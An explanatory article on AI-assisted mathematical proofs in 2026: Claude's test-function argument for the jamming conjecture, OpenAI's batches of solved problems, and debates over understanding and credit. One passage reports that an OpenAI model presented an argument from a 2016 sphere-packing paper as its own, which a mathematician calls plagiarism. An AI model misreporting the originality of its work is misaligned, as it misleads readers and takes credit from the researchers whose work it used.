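The proof uses a standard trick for finding an unknown number in an equation without solving the equation. Suppose a function p is positive between 0 and π, is zero at both ends, and satisfies p″ = −a · p for some unknown a. Multiply both sides by sin t and integrate from 0 to π. Integrating by parts twice moves the derivatives from p to sin t, whose second derivative is −sin t. The result is

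(1 − a) · ∫ p sin t dt = 0

Both p and sin t are positive, so the integral can't be zero, and a must be 1. The multiplier, here sin t, is called a test function, and the trick works only if the test function is suitable.

The jamming equations involve two functions of a variable t that runs from −∞ to ∞. One of them, f, falls from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. The other, p, comes from a probability distribution and is positive everywhere. To write the equations compactly, let L stand for the operation

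L[g] = (c/2) · g″ − A · g′

where A is a particular function of t that is the same in both equations. Three facts are then available:

- f satisfies L[f] = −c · f(1 − f).
- For any smooth test function ξ that dies away fast enough at both ends, ∫ p · (L[ξ] + (b − a)ξ) dt = 0. This is the equation for p after integration by parts.
- D = 2N, where D = ∫ p · (f′)² dt and N = ∫ p · f²(1 − f) dt. This is the condition that the system sits exactly at the edge of stability, and the 2014 team had already derived it.

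Claude's choice was ξ = f(1 − f). The function f would not work by itself, because it stays near 1 on the left, where p grows. Multiplying by 1 − f makes the product vanish at both ends. The rules for differentiating products give

L[f(1 − f)] = (1 − 2f) · L[f] − c(f′)²

Replacing L[f] with −c · f(1 − f), putting the result into the second fact and using c = 2b − 1 leaves

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) · K, where K = ∫ p · f(1 − f) dt

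The left side is zero because D = 2N. If K isn't zero, a + b = 1.

Showing that K is positive took more work. It is enough to show that f stays between 0 and 1, as it does in numerical solutions. The upper limit is easy to prove. If f had a maximum above 1, f′ would be zero there and the equation would reduce to f″ = −2f(1 − f), which is positive, but f″ can't be positive at a maximum. The same argument fails for the lower limit because f″ can be positive at a minimum. The equation does have other solutions that dip below zero.

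The proof rules those out by going back to a function F of two variables, which has f as a limit. F starts as a step function with values 0 and 1. It then changes according to an equation of the Fisher–KPP type, which biologists use to describe an advantageous gene spreading through a population. The growth term is proportional to F(1 − F), so it vanishes at 0 and 1, and F can't cross either value.

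Zamponi described the infinite-dimensional theory to Physics World as "mathematically rigorous", but he and Parisi are more cautious in the paper. They assume that the underlying solution exists and has a particular power-law form near jamming, and they do not prove that F converges to a suitable f. They say that a fully rigorous construction would require extending work by Michel Talagrand and Dmitry Panchenko on a model of disordered magnets. The new argument proves a + b = 1 within the theory as physicists use it.

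### Forty prompts

Parisi had the idea to ask an AI model, according to Physics World. The problem suited an AI model because it had a precise conjecture and a known numerical answer. The two physicists chose Claude because they considered it better than similar models at coding and mathematical reasoning.

Parisi and Zamponi first had Opus 4.7 study the equations numerically and write a C++ program to solve them, which reproduced the 2014 results. This gave them a precise check of the conjecture. It may also have helped the model, which had worked with the equations at length by the time they asked it to prove that a + b = 1. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* gives 40 as the number of prompts needed for a publishable solution, but that is the total for the whole conversation, including the numerical work.

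Parisi sent the output to Zamponi, who told Live Science that he read it on an airplane and quickly saw that the central idea was right. The first version contained mistakes, but accounts differ on how serious they were. Lee reports "a lot of errors", Physics World calls them minor, and the paper mentions "some inconsistencies" that Parisi and Zamponi pointed out and the model corrected by itself. None of the three says what the mistakes were. Lee also writes that the researchers built on Claude's suggestions to reach a more solid proof, which makes the model's part sound smaller than it does in the paper, where Parisi and Zamponi write that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us".

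A second Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined some minor steps. Claude wrote the first draft of the proof, and the physicists edited it, cutting parts they found obscure and unnecessary. They checked the argument by hand. The numerical work supported the conclusion and the claim that f stays between 0 and 1, but it could not show that the reasoning was valid. The physicists did not report a version of the proof for a proof-checking program. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published the paper on 1 July, about a month after the preprint.

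Parisi and Zamponi are the only authors. Their abstract says they obtained the proof "through interaction with Claude" and verified it, and they name both versions of the model. Zamponi went further and told Physics World that the "core intuition" was the AI's.

### Why two experts missed it

Integration by parts with a test function is a routine technique, and both physicists had known the equations for twelve years, but they say at the end of their paper that they never tried it. They had been looking for a deep, hidden relationship between the two functions, and the many terms that cancel in the full equations made the simple argument hard to see. It was reasonable to expect a deep relationship, since Wyart's theory gives the same relation from mechanics. Zamponi told Live Science that this agreement had seemed to call for "entirely new physical concepts".

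He also said that a pure mathematician who worked on such equations full time might have found the solution. In his view, Claude gave the two of them access to mathematical training outside their usual field. Bucci (2026) offers a similar explanation in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*. A language model has learned from millions of examples of mathematical reasoning, including choices of test functions and changes of variable. When a new problem resembles familiar ones, the model can suggest a plausible step that nobody has tried in that setting, which people can then check.

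This explanation fits the jamming proof well, because checking the suggestion takes half a page of algebra, but it doesn't show that Claude found the step by recalling something similar. Zamponi considers it moot whether Claude did, since he and Parisi could not find the step and the model could.

### How the case differs from the MIMO proof

Of the 2026 cases, Parisi and Zamponi's is the closest to Papailiopoulos's. In both, experts gave a model a problem from their own earlier work and put their names on the paper only after checking the argument. But the physicists asked for much less than Papailiopoulos, who needed a whole proof. They already had the equations, the stability condition and the numerical answer, and mainly lacked one good test function.

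A model can produce a convincing argument for a false statement. The numerical answer also made this less of a worry, because a + b = 1 had held in every calculation since 2014. No comparable calculation existed for exact recovery in MIMO detection.

Parisi and Zamponi were better able than Papailiopoulos to judge what the model gave them. Parisi had invented the form of the replica method behind the equations, and both men knew the calculus used in the new steps. Zamponi could therefore recognise the idea on a first reading, whereas Papailiopoulos could not follow his proof until the two models had simplified it. The physicists used only Anthropic's models and found the inconsistencies themselves.

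The MIMO theorem is in one respect more complete than the jamming proof, which depends on parts of a physical theory that nobody has yet made rigorous.

Parisi and Zamponi deposited the full text of their conversations with Claude in Zenodo, an open research archive, so readers can see the prompts, the early mistakes and any hints. Outsiders can use these transcripts to check the statement that Opus 4.7 needed little supervision. No such transcripts are public for the MIMO proof. Zamponi told Physics World that if an AI model sparks a new idea, the record of how it did so should be public.

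Zamponi has since tried the same approach on another problem, in which spheres arrive one at a time at random positions and stay there. He told Live Science that the AI greatly speeds up writing and optimising code for this problem, but that he has had to supply "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas" himself.

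## OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 and the wave that followed

Parisi and Zamponi asked a model about one equation they had known for twelve years. On 1 August 2026, about a week before Papailiopoulos's proof made the news, OpenAI published ten results at once. All came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The list below follows OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*:

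| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions |
| Codes | Exponentially better upper limits on the size of a binary code with a given minimum Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two strings differ) |
| Group theory | The first group shown not to be "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way |
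| Operator algebras | A disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that an algebraic object built from certain groups always determines the group |
| Circuit complexity | New lower limits on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of a matrix |
| Quantum games | An exponential parallel repetition theorem |
| Lattices | A proof that finding the nearest lattice point is hard even approximately |
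| Convex geometry | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point |
| Ramsey theory | A much larger lower limit for a colouring problem of Paul Erdős |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two more Erdős problems |

OpenAI originally wrote that nobody had made progress on the central question in any of the ten problems for at least ten years, according to a link post by Willison (2026). The company has since changed this wording, which did not fit at least two of the problems. The claim also covered only the problems that OpenAI published, which it calls "a selection". OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it picked the problems it gave to the model.

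The cost is uncertain too. Willison understood it to be less than $2,000 per problem at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. The current version of the announcement gives roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to solve "these problems", which reads like a total for all ten, or about $200 each. The figure covers only finding the solutions. People at OpenAI then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each. OpenAI also released the model's narration of how it reached each solution, but not the prompts.

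### The missing failures

Willison noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on but failed to solve. That number matters to anyone deciding whether to try the model on another problem, and it is missing for the MIMO proof too.

Suppose each attempt cost $200. If OpenAI tried 20 problems to get its ten results, the model solved half of them, at $400 per solution. If it tried 1,000, the model solved one in a hundred, at $20,000 per solution. The published results would look the same in both cases. A mathematician with one favourite problem would probably try the model in the first case and might not bother in the second.

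OpenAI supplied some of the missing numbers with its next large release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the problems attempted. The model had tried about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

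The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 32 hours per problem on the list and 51 per full solution. That is still very little time for problems that experts had failed to solve for years. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

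Knowing which problems a model has solved also makes it easier for other models to solve them. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces soon after the August announcement. So some of the ten were within reach of publicly available models. But whoever ran those tests knew that a proof existed and which way the answer went, whereas before the announcement they would have had to pick the right problem out of thousands.

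### Quantum games played many times at once

Henry Yuen had worked on parallel repetition for a couple of years as a graduate student. It was the right problem to give a model, but he tried it a month too early, with a weaker one. He describes what happened to the problem in a post he wrote the day after the release.

The theorem is about games in which two players cooperate against a referee. The referee sends each player a question, and the players answer without communicating. In a standard example, each question is a random 0 or 1, and each player answers 0 or 1. The players win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and agree in the other three cases. By always answering 0, they win 75% of the time, and no strategy without entanglement does better. If they share entangled particles and measure them before answering, they can win about 85% of the time, although entanglement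 doesn't let them send messages.

Now suppose the referee plays two copies at once, and the players must win both. Playing each copy separately, without entanglement, they succeed 9 times in 16. They can do better by letting their answers in one copy depend on the questions in the other:

- The first player answers 0 and 0, except that on questions 1 and 0 the answers are 1 and 0.
- The second player answers 0 and 0, except that on questions 0 and 1 the answers are 0 and 1.

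This wins both copies for 10 of the 16 combinations of questions. With many copies there is more room for such coordination, so it isn't obvious how fast the chance of winning them all falls.

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that if two players without entanglement can't win a game with certainty, their chance of winning every copy played at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Theorists use this to make cheating unlikely when a verifier questions two untrusted parties, without adding rounds, because the verifier can ask all the questions at once.

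Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance also goes to zero for entangled players, but his proof only showed a polynomial rate. With n = 10,000 copies, a made-up polynomial rate of 1/n^(1/4) gives a 10% chance of winning every one, while an exponential rate of 0.99ⁿ gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It remained open whether the true rate was exponential, and Yuen always meant to come back to the question. About a month before the release, he gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which didn't make much progress.

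A common way to prove such theorems is by contradiction. If the players could win all the copies too often, they could use that strategy to win a single copy more often than is possible. With entanglement, the difficulty is that the shared quantum state they need depends on both questions, and each player sees only one. Yuen identifies the crux of the new proof as a particular Uhlmann transformation, an operation on one part of a shared state, which brings all these states into line. The model found it using a resolvent, the inverse of a matrix plus a multiple of the identity. (The LMMSE formula contains one as well.)

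By Yuen's account, the proof starts where his paper left off and overcomes the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in operator theory probably collectively know. He thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would try this approach or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the answers frustrating.

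The write-up also disappointed him. It explains routine definitions at length, then introduces the decisive step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. He writes that in a human paper, this would make him suspect that the authors had something to hide. He thinks OpenAI could have improved it with "a couple more prompts". Papailiopoulos spent days having his proof rewritten for the same reason.

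Yuen's paper had left the question open, and OpenAI chose to give it to the model. The company says that its system generated the mathematical argument, and that its staff helped prepare the manuscript and the Lean proof and take responsibility for their correctness. It does not say whether any of them understood the proof as Papailiopoulos understood his. The check available at release was the Lean proof, which the model had written. Yuen, the obvious person to read the argument, had not yet read it.

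OpenAI also declined to name a human author, since that would misrepresent how it got the proofs. Papailiopoulos dealt with the same problem by listing himself as the sole author and crediting the models in a footnote.

### Where the MIMO proof fits in 2026

The year's results began in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The jamming, cycle double cover and Jacobian results came next, followed by Astra's ten results and the MIMO theorem.

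Much larger results came in the autumn. In early September OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation does. Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

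djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the change. The method was to rank open problems by how often papers mention them and then count how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

A count of mentions measures fame rather than difficulty or importance, and it works best for problems with a settled name. The MIMO question had no such name and few people were working on it, so it would almost certainly not appear on the list. Mentions also build up over time, so a problem solved in 1995 may have had less chance to collect them than one that stayed open until 2026. This could make the human record look worse than it was, though probably not by enough to explain such a large difference. The count also doesn't separate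 problems that a model solved alone from those where people did much of the work, and djbinder mentions both kinds in the opening.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would be a natural conclusion to draw from the Jacobian case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372, although the two sets overlap. In this respect the MIMO theorem, a general proof, is typical of what the models produced.

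The MIMO result is less typical in how it came about. Most of the famous results came from companies running models that nobody else could use, but Papailiopoulos used two models that were already on sale. He chose the question because he wanted to know the answer.

### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected on 11 September to how companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. Tao published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and it had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

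The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be a good test because people could rarely solve one without a new insight, which others then simplified and taught until it reached a textbook. If a model produces the solution without the rest of this process, the solution is no longer a good sign of understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work properly.

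Yuen's experience supports them, and so does the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that proof for much of her career. She told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that it had irrelevant citations, and that its key claims were so scattered that she had to ask Astra to assemble them. On 7 October Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 results.

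Other cases from the same year turned out better, because enough people wanted to understand the solutions and worked to do so. Graph theorists rewrote the cycle double cover proof within weeks, and Tao explained most of the Jacobian counterexample two days after it appeared. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture led to at least five further papers, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

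The number of specialists limits how often this can happen. If one person spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, as Papailiopoulos did on his proof, reading them all would take nearly 14 years. Many mathematicians can share the work, but any one result may interest only a handful of them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) makes this its main complaint and calls the October release "industrial pollution". In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. That process needs human attention, and DeMillo and Lipton now argue that large numbers of unreadable proofs use it up.

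Calling it "noise" goes too far, though. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider repairs normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. A correct theorem is useful even before anyone understands it, if only because it helps people decide which direction to pursue.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies differently in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that its form has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, so a community understands it collectively. The comparison is only partly apt, since people wrote those pages and somebody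 understood each part at the time.

The medallists' concern about attribution could also affect how mathematicians behave. Tao warned in September that they may stop sharing promising research directions. Results like the parallel repetition proof, which began from a paper that Yuen had published openly, could then be lost. Aaronson agrees that the companies should behave better, but he rejects the view that they should leave open problems alone, because anyone is free to solve a mathematical problem.

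### How much was new

Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender are long-standing critics of AI companies. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese version of their September opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, they argue that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than the companies made them seem. In their view, the companies promote such results, and describe their software in human terms, to make that software look like an early form of general intelligence.

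OpenAI overstated the novelty of its August results. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which the model presented as its own, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Miller considers this plagiarism. The non-sofic group combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so mathematicians had made progress on the problem in the preceding decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

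But a theorem can be new even if its ingredients are old. Nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". The MIMO proof is similar, since engineers already had the detector and mathematicians all the inequalities.

Some later results are harder to describe as recombination. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof relies on a bizarre and completely new kind of code. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that two of the October solutions used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. The problems had almost nothing in common, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Both reactions came after Gebru and Bender's article, so they don't show that it was wrong about the summer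 results, but they make its argument a poor guide to the autumn ones.

The complaints about credit were easier to avoid. Papailiopoulos discussed the earlier literature with specialists and revised his comparison before posting the September version of his paper. OpenAI sent the parallel repetition proof to Yuen and a few others only a couple of days before the release, and Yuen hadn't had time to look at it.
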